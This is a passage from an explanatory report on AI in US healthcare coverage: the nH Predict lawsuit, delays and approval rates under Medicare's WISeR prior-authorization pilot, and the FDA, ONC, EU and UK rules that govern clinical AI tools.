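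If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials and win 90% of the time, they win 180 of 200 appeals. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were justified, to 99.98%, if none were. The appeals cannot narrow that range, because the patients who appeal are not a random sample. Families with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case fewer than 90% of all denials would be wrong. But very ill patients may have equally strong cases and be too sick to pursue them.

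A more basic problem is that an appeal tests a decision to deny coverage, while nH Predict estimates a number of days. A successful appeal does not show how many days the estimate was off. The success rate also leaves out patients whose coverage was never cut off, including those who went home on or before the predicted day. In the example of ten patients like Mrs Doyle, suppose coverage ends for everyone still there on day 16, and only the patient who needs 30 days appeals. If she wins, the success rate is 100%, even though the predictions were exactly right on average.

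Federal figures on appeals are better, but they do not measure the tool's accuracy either. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests to enter skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it reviewed denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals. They won 97% of appeals against denials issued by naviHealth. The company says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for these decisions a year before these requests.

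Because patients appealed a much larger share of these denials, the figures say more about the denials themselves. If each successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all the denials were wrong:

0.18 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

Since the insurers denied 12% of requests, they wrongly refused at least 2, and possibly as many as about 12, of every 100 patients at first. The inspector general raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed, and concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, which is serious whatever software they used.

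To measure nH Predict's accuracy, researchers would need its predictions for every patient in a group, including those who never faced a denial. They would compare each prediction with how long the patient needed skilled care, ideally in facilities where neither staff nor insurers had seen the prediction. They could then report the typical error in days and how often patients needed care for much longer than predicted.

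In their letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it had issued, how long patients had stayed when they received one, and how often they appealed successfully. They also asked how many patients received another notice after winning an appeal, and how soon. These questions don't cover the predicted stays, so the answers alone could not show how closely the notices followed the predictions.

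### The lawsuit and the March 2026 order

The case, Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The plaintiffs want to represent all members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who have lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019.

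In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make its coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The court can therefore decide the case without finding out how accurate nH Predict is or whether any patient should have had more care.

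The two sides then disagreed about which documents the company had to hand over. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must provide | UnitedHealth need not provide |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on its design, approval and use, and the names of the people who developed it | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
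| Coverage decisions | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on expected savings | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
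| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |
| Notices ending coverage | Contact details of staff involved in notices to 300 members of the proposed class | Contact details of the thousands of other staff involved |

The staff records matter most for the 1% target because they should show whether naviHealth judged coordinators by how closely stays matched the predictions, and what happened to those who missed the target. The plaintiffs cannot rerun the model or examine how widely stays varied among similar patients, because the data and code are exempt from disclosure. But the company must also hand over documents that analyse nH Predict, so if it has tested the tool's accuracy, the plaintiffs should receive the results. The public may not see those results unless they become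 part of the court record.

Elkins accepted the company's evidence that it does not use nH Predict in inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. She left the main dispute, whether the tool makes coverage decisions, for later. Her order also cites the Senate report as confirming that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The senators, however, describe the comparison as starting with the purchase of naviHealth in 2020.

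Later rulings have dealt with procedure. On September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to amend its answer to the lawsuit to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the human review they had been promised. Allowing the defence does not mean that the court accepts it. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company also reserved its arguments that Medicare law overrides the remaining claims, that the plaintiffs did not complete the required appeals and that they sued the wrong party.

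In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. It required the case to be ready for trial by about December 6, 2027. At the September hearing, Elkins moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence from September 14 to October 14 and told both sides to propose changes to the other dates, so the trial may start later.

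## Do AI recommendations delay care?

Some Medicare patients have waited weeks longer for treatment since January 2026, when private companies in six states began using AI to review their doctors' requests. Official records and hospital reports document many of the waits, but not how much of the delay the AI caused. Much of the delay came from a new approval requirement, unfinished software, and decision letters that the companies failed to send. There is less evidence on whether AI recommendations delay care inside hospitals and clinics.

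### Three routes to delay

An AI recommendation can delay care by wrongly reassuring a clinician. Suppose an AI tool rates a rehabilitation patient's breathlessness as routine when her heart is failing, so the doctor sees her the next morning instead of that evening. Her treatment starts about 12 hours late, but the chart shows only an ordinary overnight wait, so nobody is likely to record a delay.

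Unclear AI output can delay care because someone has to check it. If an AI-generated discharge summary mentions a pulmonary embolism but no scan, a careful doctor will phone the ward and wait for an answer before changing the patient's anticoagulant. That delay may be worthwhile, since the call would expose any mistake in the summary.

Software can also delay care by sending a request to a slower queue. An insurer's system might approve a straightforward request within minutes and pass a less clear one to a human reviewer with hundreds of cases waiting. The second patient would lose days or weeks, even if the software never recommends a refusal and the reviewer approves the request.

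The evidence on false reassurance and checking time is limited. None of the clinical studies in earlier sections measured how much AI output delayed treatment. The Swedish breast-screening trial comes closest for false reassurance. In that trial, cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which radiologists could have caught earlier, were no more common with AI. This is evidence against a large delay from false reassurance in breast screening, but weak evidence about AI summaries.

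The median visit to Penda Health's Kenyan clinics took 3.4 minutes longer with AI advice. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, that is 68 extra minutes, so the last patient could wait more than an hour longer. But clinicians may have spent some of that time writing fuller notes or acting on good advice, not just checking it, and the researchers did not report whether other patients waited longer. Delays from slower insurance queues are better documented because insurers and their contractors have to record when they receive and answer requests.

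### Medicare's pilot and the case for it

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in January 2026. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031. It applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, not to the private Medicare Advantage plans whose care coordinators used nH Predict.

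Traditional Medicare had required prior authorization for only a short list of services. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News) that the pilot added 13 more, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose one technology company in each state to review the requests.

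CMS argues that some doctors provide these services to patients who do not need them. Spending figures support its concern about skin substitutes. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the WISeR services cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of that, and their average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. A Medicare advisory commission had also flagged kyphoplasty, a procedure for spinal fractures, as overused, according to KFF Health News.

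Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the pilot, told KFF Health News that the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". He acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse, so most of the doctors who now have to ask for approval have done nothing wrong.

The pilot may save less than one would expect from the $12.3 billion figure. On the day the pilot began, CMS separately introduced a flat rate for skin substitutes, which should cut spending on them by 90%, according to Think Global Health. The other services cost only about $2 billion nationwide in 2024.

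CMS has built several safeguards into the pilot. It excludes emergency care, services that patients can receive only as hospital inpatients, and treatments that would be risky to delay. The pilot does not change Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS also requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. From early 2027, doctors with a good record may be able to skip prior authorization.

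### The path of a request

Suppose Mrs Doyle's brother, who has traditional Medicare and lives in Ohio, needs an epidural. The main steps below follow *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

1. **Submission.** His clinic sends the request and his medical records to Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, either directly or through CGS, the company that processes Medicare claims there. The clinic can also give the injection without asking, but Innovaccer will then review the claim before CGS pays it.
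2. **AI-assisted assessment.** The contractor checks basic details, such as whether the doctor is enrolled in Medicare. Its software searches the records for the facts that Medicare's coverage criteria require, and a clear match can lead to quick approval.
3. **Clinician review.** If the request does not seem to meet the criteria, a licensed clinician examines it. Only a clinician can refuse it.
4. **Decision.** The contractor has a target of 72 hours to issue an approval, which CMS calls a provisional affirmation, or a refusal, which it calls a non-affirmation. The clinic also receives a tracking number for the claim.
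5. **Resubmission or appeal.** After a refusal, the clinic can send the request again with more evidence and ask for a conversation with a reviewing clinician. It can also give the injection anyway, let CGS deny the claim and then appeal.

A clinic can therefore file a formal appeal only after it has treated the patient with no promise of payment. A clinic that won't take that risk can only resubmit the request, so the right to appeal does little to shorten a patient's wait.

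The three-day target also leaves out part of the wait. Healthcare Dive reports that 31 House Democrats questioned CMS's claim that decisions take one to three days, because the count appears to stop when the contractor decides, before the doctor receives the tracking number. In Washington, a different company, Noridian, issues that number. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice*, a set of answers from Washington's contractor, explains that CMS advised contractors to announce outcomes before the number was ready to avoid delaying care. A contractor could therefore meet its target while a clinic was still waiting for the number it needs to schedule the treatment.

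### How long patients waited

The most detailed reports of patients' waits come from Washington State. Howie (2026), in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, reports that authorizations at the University of Washington's four hospitals used to take one to three days but were now taking 15 to 20. In an April survey by the state hospital association, 16 hospitals described similar problems. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that these hospitals used to carry out the procedures within about two weeks, but approval alone was now taking four to eight weeks.

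The hospitals have an interest in the result because they have to do the extra paperwork. It is also unclear what the earlier figure of one to three days measured, since traditional Medicare did not require approval for most of these services before 2026. Still, letters from CMS confirm that contractors in several states were missing deadlines. The agency challenged four of the six contractors within three months of the launch, according to the letters, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

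| Contractor | State | CMS's letter, 2026 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | February 20 | Online portal still not working after an extension to February 5 |
| Zyter | Arizona | February 27 | No decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | March 17 | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

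Genzeon took full responsibility and told CMS that it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month late, that the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review, and that it had been meeting deadlines since February 28. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

Accounts differ on which company CMS ordered to submit a corrective action plan. Hanson names Innovaccer in an article that Newsweek produced with an AI assistant. Cohen (2026) names Virtix in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, an EFF article on an earlier batch of records. CMS may have required a plan from both.

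Status reports in the earlier batch show that contractors missed the 72-hour target for a significant number of requests. One request, an extreme case, went unanswered for 83 days. EFF also released doctors' answers to a March feedback form about Innovaccer. One doctor had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number and had cancelled operations in the meantime. Another wrote that three patients had cried at the bedside while waiting for approval of kyphoplasty. Doctors with bad experiences are probably more likely to fill in such a form, so the answers don't show how common these problems are.

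A refusal can add further weeks of delay. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that doctors in Arizona spent over an hour on the phone trying to arrange a conversation with a reviewing clinician, then waited weeks for it. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* describes patients in Washington who were refused nerve stimulators for severe incontinence and whose doctors faced an appeals process that could take weeks.

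Some of the reported delays affected payment rather than treatment. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that claims took six to eight weeks to be paid instead of the promised 15 days. Late payment can strain a clinic, but it does not mean that patients waited for care.

CMS's letters cover only the first three months, when problems with new software are most likely. The agency also responded to some of the trouble. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April the agency postponed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time for "operational readiness". But the University of Washington was still reporting waits of 15 to 20 days at the end of May, so delays there continued past the first three months.

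### How many requests won approval

Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

Approval was more common in Texas. The contractor there initially approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's lawsuit and summarised by AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the 62% as the share approved on the doctor's first try, so some of the later approvals may have followed a resubmission with better records. Either way, more than half of the requests that failed at first (22 of every 38) came from patients who eventually qualified and who may have waited longer as a result.

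AASM's summary compares the Texas figures with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage nationally. That comparison is unfair to WISeR. CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected doctors of overusing them, so a lower approval rate is to be expected.

Innovaccer reported an approval rate of about 80% for Ohio in August, in slides published as the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). The company had logged 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed about 22% of them, for example because the service was not part of the pilot, and was waiting for medical records in another 15%. These shares and the 80% add up to 117%, so the 80% must refer only to cases that Innovaccer had decided. If it had decided all the rest, the number of approvals was:

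45,000 × (1 − 0.22 − 0.15) × 0.80 ≈ 22,700

Innovaccer approved about half of all the cases. On the same assumptions, it refused about 5,700, fewer than the 6,750 that were waiting for records. An approval rate can therefore look reassuring while thousands of patients are still waiting for an answer.

### Which cases a human sees

CMS wants software to approve as many requests as possible without human involvement, which a question-and-answer sheet from Warren County, New Jersey, calls "auto-approvals." Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says it never uses its technology to deny care, only to automate approvals. Even if that is true, the software can still have a large effect on patients, because it determines who gets an immediate answer and who has to wait for a person to review the request.

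Jeremy Friese, the chief executive of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases in which the clinical data supports approval. The 88% covers only those cases, not all requests. For example, if a contractor received 1,000 requests and the records supported 800 of them, the software would approve 704 at once. The other 96 and the 200 unsupported requests would wait for human review.

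About a third of the 296 patients in that queue should get approval. Even if they wait three weeks, the median wait across all 1,000 patients will still be a few minutes, because most patients get an immediate answer. CMS would need to publish the waits for cases that go to a clinician, since a median for all requests would not show those delays.

Automatic approval also changes the mix of cases that clinicians review. In this example, 20% of all requests lack support, but 68% of those in the human queue do. A clinician who finds good reason to refuse about two of every three cases may start to expect a refusal and look less carefully for evidence in the patient's favour. Automation bias could add to this, because she knows the software did not approve the case. The contractor could test for both effects by secretly adding to her queue some requests that the software would have approved and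 counting how many she refuses.

Nobody reviews the 704 automatic approvals before treatment. If the software approves a request by mistake, Medicare may pay for an unnecessary procedure, but no patient waits for an answer. Whether a request goes to a person may also depend on how the clinic writes or sends its records. Innovaccer told the Ohio doctors that processing works best through its portal, so a patient whose clinic faxes its notes might wait longer than an equally eligible patient whose clinic uses the portal.

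EFF argues that human review alone is probably not enough to protect patients, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Reviewers also need time to study each request and the authority to overrule the AI. Jeb Shepard, policy director of Washington's medical association, told Howie that some doctors doubted whether a trained physician was reviewing refusals at all. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* states that a licensed, board-certified physician reviews every refusal. Both could be right if the physician spends very little time on each case.

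Insurers' AI can also repeat past mistakes in its training data. Michelle Mello, a co-author of a Stanford study of insurers' AI, warned in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* (2026) that AI could replicate or even worsen "a bad human system" because its training data comes from that system. She added that the researchers had also found "real positives alongside the risks".

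Based on the inspector general's figures, 1,000 nursing-facility requests would include 120 denials, of which appeals would have corrected only about 20. Software trained on these requests would learn from the other 100 denials to refuse similar patients, although nobody had checked whether those denials were right. Software that compares records with written coverage criteria may avoid this problem, but the public knows little about the data behind the WISeR contractors' systems.

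Automatic approval could be one of the benefits of insurers' AI. A patient whose request clearly meets the criteria gains nothing from a human review that ends in the same answer, and each automatic approval leaves clinicians more time for difficult cases.

### How the contractors earn money

Contractors in Medicare's WISeR pilot receive a share of the money Medicare saves when their reviews prevent payment for a service. By contrast, according to GAO, the companies that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they earn no more by refusing payment. Those companies must follow the contractors' decisions on the selected services, and GAO concluded that the pilot effectively transfers decision-making authority to the contractors.

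Howie cites an American Heart Association report that puts the contractors' share at 10% to 20% of the savings. On a $1,000 injection, a contractor with a 15% share would earn $150 if Medicare never paid for the injection and nothing if it did.

CMS pays contractors less if they score poorly on timeliness and accuracy, but EFF found that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. In the example, the contractor would still earn at least $135 for a refusal. It would lose the whole amount if an appeal overturned the refusal, so wrongful refusals are most profitable when clinics and patients give up.

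This arrangement gives contractors a reason to refuse requests, but less reason to answer them slowly, because a late approval earns nothing and can lower the quality score. The incentive could still cause delay indirectly, since every wrongful refusal forces the clinic to resubmit, appeal or abandon the treatment. GAO decided that the pay structure and new technology could affect decisions, but it did not find that contractors had refused care for profit, and it noted that the eventual effect on coverage was unclear.

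### Fewer treatments

In a research letter published in JAMA in October 2026, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University measured how use of these services changed. HealthDay (2026) reports that they used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the pilot's first six months with the previous two years. They then subtracted the change in the other states and the District of Columbia over the same period to separate the pilot's effect from national trends.

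Visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, or about 110 a month. Visits for the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, or about 56 a month. TechTarget reports an overall fall of about 20%, but these figures imply a combined fall of about 16%, because injections were much more common in the data.

The pilot probably caused most of the fall. The researchers found no significant change in services that did not need approval, so a general decline in medical visits is an unlikely explanation. The new flat rate for skin substitutes may have affected the other services, but it does not easily explain the fall in injections. The rate also applied nationally, so it would have reduced use in the comparison states too.

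Neprash stressed that the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If doctors had been giving injections to patients who would not benefit, a 15% fall could be a success. It could also mean that patients in pain gave up. A third possibility is that some patients received their injections later. The first half of 2026 had 181 days, so if every injection from January onwards took place 27 days late, the number in those six months would fall by:

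27 ÷ 181 ≈ 15%

Every patient would still have received their injections, but almost four weeks later. The delays reported in Washington make it plausible that postponement explains part of the fall. Monthly figures could help settle this, because a one-off postponement would cause a sharp initial drop and then a return to normal, whereas lost treatments would keep the numbers low.

### Was the AI responsible?

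The delays have several possible causes, most of which could have occurred without AI. The most basic is the approval requirement itself. Any review takes time, so patients who previously needed no approval would have waited longer even if humans had done all the reviewing. Because software can approve clear requests at once, the pilot may have delayed care compared with having no requirement, but by less than a fully manual review would have.

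Staffing also mattered. Innovaccer told the Ohio doctors that it was receiving substantially more work than projected, including 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails every weekday. About 70% of them were requests for status updates, so slow answers were creating more work for the staff. Hospitals in Washington had to add staff to handle the paperwork.

Many faults were in ordinary software. Howie reports that Virtix had designed its portal for individuals, so when a hospital employee was off sick, her colleagues could not follow up on her cases. Virtix also made clinics send all the documents again whenever they resubmitted a request, though it later began testing a way to carry them forward. These faults can delay a request even if the AI has assessed it correctly.

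Ohio provides the best evidence that delays could occur without an unfavourable AI recommendation. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the system was fully working. In March, doctors in Ohio were still complaining of weeks-long waits. If automatic approval was still in effect, those delays must have come from other parts of the process, such as communication or the tracking numbers. The released records do not show when automatic approval ended, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

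Some refusals also appeared to contain errors, which doctors suspected AI had caused. Webb told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the contractor refused the request because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Such mistakes resemble the hallucinations and lost negatives found in AI summaries. Friese said he had not heard of any hallucinations.

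The refusals alone don't show whether the AI made these errors, because a hurried person can also misread "no numbness" or copy the wrong part of the spine. If it did, human review also failed, since a clinician was supposed to confirm each refusal. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the systems' accuracy, bias or hallucinations. EFF's list of the records released so far includes a guide to audits and quality measures, but no results from such tests.

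To measure the AI's effect, CMS could send a random sample of requests to clinicians who work without it, using the same criteria and the same number of staff per request. It could then compare how long patients in each group waited and how many refusals were later overturned. The House Democrats asked for simpler figures, including the average time from a contractor's decision until the doctor receives the tracking number, and from the first submission to final payment. Those figures would show where delays occur, but not whether the AI caused them.

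## What checks apply to AI tools used by clinicians?

Few federal rules in the United States require testing of whether AI summaries and AI scribes are accurate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software only if it counts as a medical device. The federal health IT office has decided to drop its rule that suppliers of records software must disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they work. This leaves most of the checking to hospitals. European and British rules are stricter as written, but the main European requirements do not apply yet. No published study appears to show whether any of these measures reduces errors or harm to patients.

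| Measure | Failure it addresses | Who enforces it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Unsafe software, and advice whose basis a clinician cannot review | FDA | In force, with an exemption for much decision support |
| US disclosure rule for predictive tools (HTI-1) | Hidden training data, limits and performance | Federal health IT office | Ends on December 28 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Automation bias and weak human oversight | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
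| NHS England guidance on AI scribes | Scribes put into use without safety checks | NHS organisations, and the UK device regulator for scribes that count as devices | In use since April 2025 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Poor local testing, monitoring and error reporting | Nobody | Voluntary since September 2025 |
| Hospital audits and limits on use | Errors in the hospital's own notes | The hospital | Varies by hospital |

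### When software counts as a medical device

Congress exempted some clinical software from the device rules in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Decision support qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
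3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Under the first criterion, software that reads mammograms or brain scans is a device. The third excludes software that advises patients directly from this exemption.

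*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions that were not in the law. For example, the FDA had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device, partly because of the risk of automation bias. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

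That change could affect overconfidence, because a list such as "pneumonia or heart failure" reminds the doctor that the diagnosis is open, while a single answer does not. The developer also has to judge when only one option is appropriate, and an overconfident system gets that kind of judgement wrong.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. They add that the FDA commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, although the document does not specifically mention AI. The guidance is not binding, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*.

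### Can the clinician review the basis?

The fourth criterion is the closest American device law comes to a test for opacity. Suppose software recommends an antibiotic for Mrs Doyle. Her doctor can weigh the same evidence and disagree if the software shows the X-ray report, the blood results and the guideline it applied, but not if it shows only "pneumonia, 90%". In the second case, the software is more likely to count as a device. A developer who wants to avoid the device rules therefore has a reason to make its product easier to check. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA expects developers of exempt software to provide clear, accessible documentation.

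The test is harder to apply to a language model, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the recommendation. This arguably doesn't matter if the doctor can see all the relevant evidence, since she needs to know whether the evidence supports the antibiotic, not how the model arrived at it. But she can't judge that from the model's reasons if the software never passed the model a negative scan report, because the reasons will look complete without it.

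The criterion also concerns the software's purpose, so a product can qualify because it lets doctors check its advice, even if most of them never do. In the experiment on drafted patient messages, physicians missed about two thirds of the planted errors, although reviewing the drafts was their whole task.

Developers normally decide for themselves whether their software meets the criteria for exemption, and the FDA does not review exempt software, including its error rate, before it goes on sale. The exemption has no accuracy threshold, so a tool that shows its evidence clearly could qualify even if it is often wrong.

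### Where summaries and AI scribes fall

AI summaries and AI scribes have no device category of their own, so their status depends on what the supplier intends them to do. Suppliers generally treat a scribe that only drafts consultation notes as documentation software, not a device. A chart summary is harder to classify, but there is a good case for exempting it if it makes no recommendation or lets the clinician check the sources. If either product suggests a diagnosis or treatment, that function is decision support and has to meet the four criteria.

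This distinction is less clear in practice. Changing "possible pulmonary embolism" to "pulmonary embolism" in a summary is in effect a diagnosis, even though the tool was not designed to diagnose and the sentence does not look like a recommendation. The device rules sort products by purpose, so they are poorly suited to catching an error that turns a documentation tool into a diagnostic one.

### The disclosure rule for predictive tools

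The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic records software. Certification is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. In 2024, 99% of hospitals had a certified system. A supplier that lost certification would risk losing most of its hospital customers, which gives ONC a strong way to enforce its rules.

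ONC used this power in its HTI-1 rule, issued in January 2024. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified software with a predictive tool have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These cover who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the supplier will monitor it. People often compare these disclosures to a nutrition label or call them a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the information had to be in plain language and could appear on the screen or behind a link. Suppliers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

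According to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, the disclosure duty covers tools that a certified supplier offers as part of its product, even if another company developed them. The rule does not require disclosure for a separate AI tool that a hospital buys from an uncertified company. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* argues that language models will probably count as predictive tools if they support decisions. On that reading, a diagnostic assistant inside the records system is covered, but a scribe that only drafts notes may not be.

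Suppose such a system gives Mrs Doyle a 35% risk of returning to hospital. Hospital staff could use the source attributes to find out whether the developer had tested the tool on patients in their late seventies, and how well it had performed. The attributes would not show which facts in her record produced the 35%. HTI-1 requires disclosure but does not set a minimum level of accuracy.

### Why ONC is removing it

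In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the source attributes and the risk-management duties as part of a wider deregulatory rule, HTI-5. ONC received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still went ahead with the cuts to AI disclosure. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes the source attributes for both predictive tools and decision support based on published evidence. Suppliers must follow the old requirements until the change takes effect on December 28, 2026.

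ONC mainly argued that the labels did not help clinicians. In its proposal, it cited a lack of evidence that they were clinically useful and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, it cited reports that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care. It also argued that compliance discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

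Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on this point opposed removal, and that some commenters replied that the main users were the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor software, not clinicians. Hospital and clinician groups also objected that they would have to do more of the vetting themselves without standard disclosures, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

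The opponents have the stronger argument. A doctor has little reason to read about training data while treating a patient, so low use at the bedside does not show that the labels were useless to a purchasing committee. National Law Review reports that the claim of low use came from developers, who bore the cost of producing the labels. But the opponents do not appear to have shown how often a hospital rejected a tool, limited its use or found a fault because of a label. A count of those decisions would have been the best test of the rule, which had been in force for less than two years.

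Much decision support is exempt from the FDA's device rules, which weakens ONC's suggestion that the FDA can oversee algorithms instead. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for those exempt tools. That rule concerns unfair treatment of particular groups, so a summariser that invented diagnoses equally often for everyone could comply with it.

The financial benefit of dropping the disclosures is unclear. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports total savings of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but these figures cover the whole rule. Legal 500 notes that ONC expects developers to invest the savings, not pass them on directly to customers. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of records software, welcomed several of ONC's changes in general terms while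 it was still evaluating the rule. Its statement does not mention the disclosures.

HTI-5 also relaxes the testing requirements for records software. Suppliers no longer have to submit plans for testing their products in real use, and they must report results only for the connections through which programs exchange data. According to National Law Review, suppliers can also attest that they followed safety-focused design instead of carrying out and reporting final usability tests. These tests can reveal that clinicians misread a screen, for example by mistaking a predicted length of stay for a discharge date. Suppliers can still run them, but hospitals that want the results will have to ask for them.

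Legal 500 reports that ONC could revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, and that a proposal might appear before the end of 2026. It is uncertain whether the proposal would include new disclosure duties.

### European and British rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

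Most clinical AI falls under the Act only if it is also a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor. Decision-support software that recommends treatment is often covered, but an AI scribe that is not a medical device usually isn't. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on a separate list of high-risk uses.

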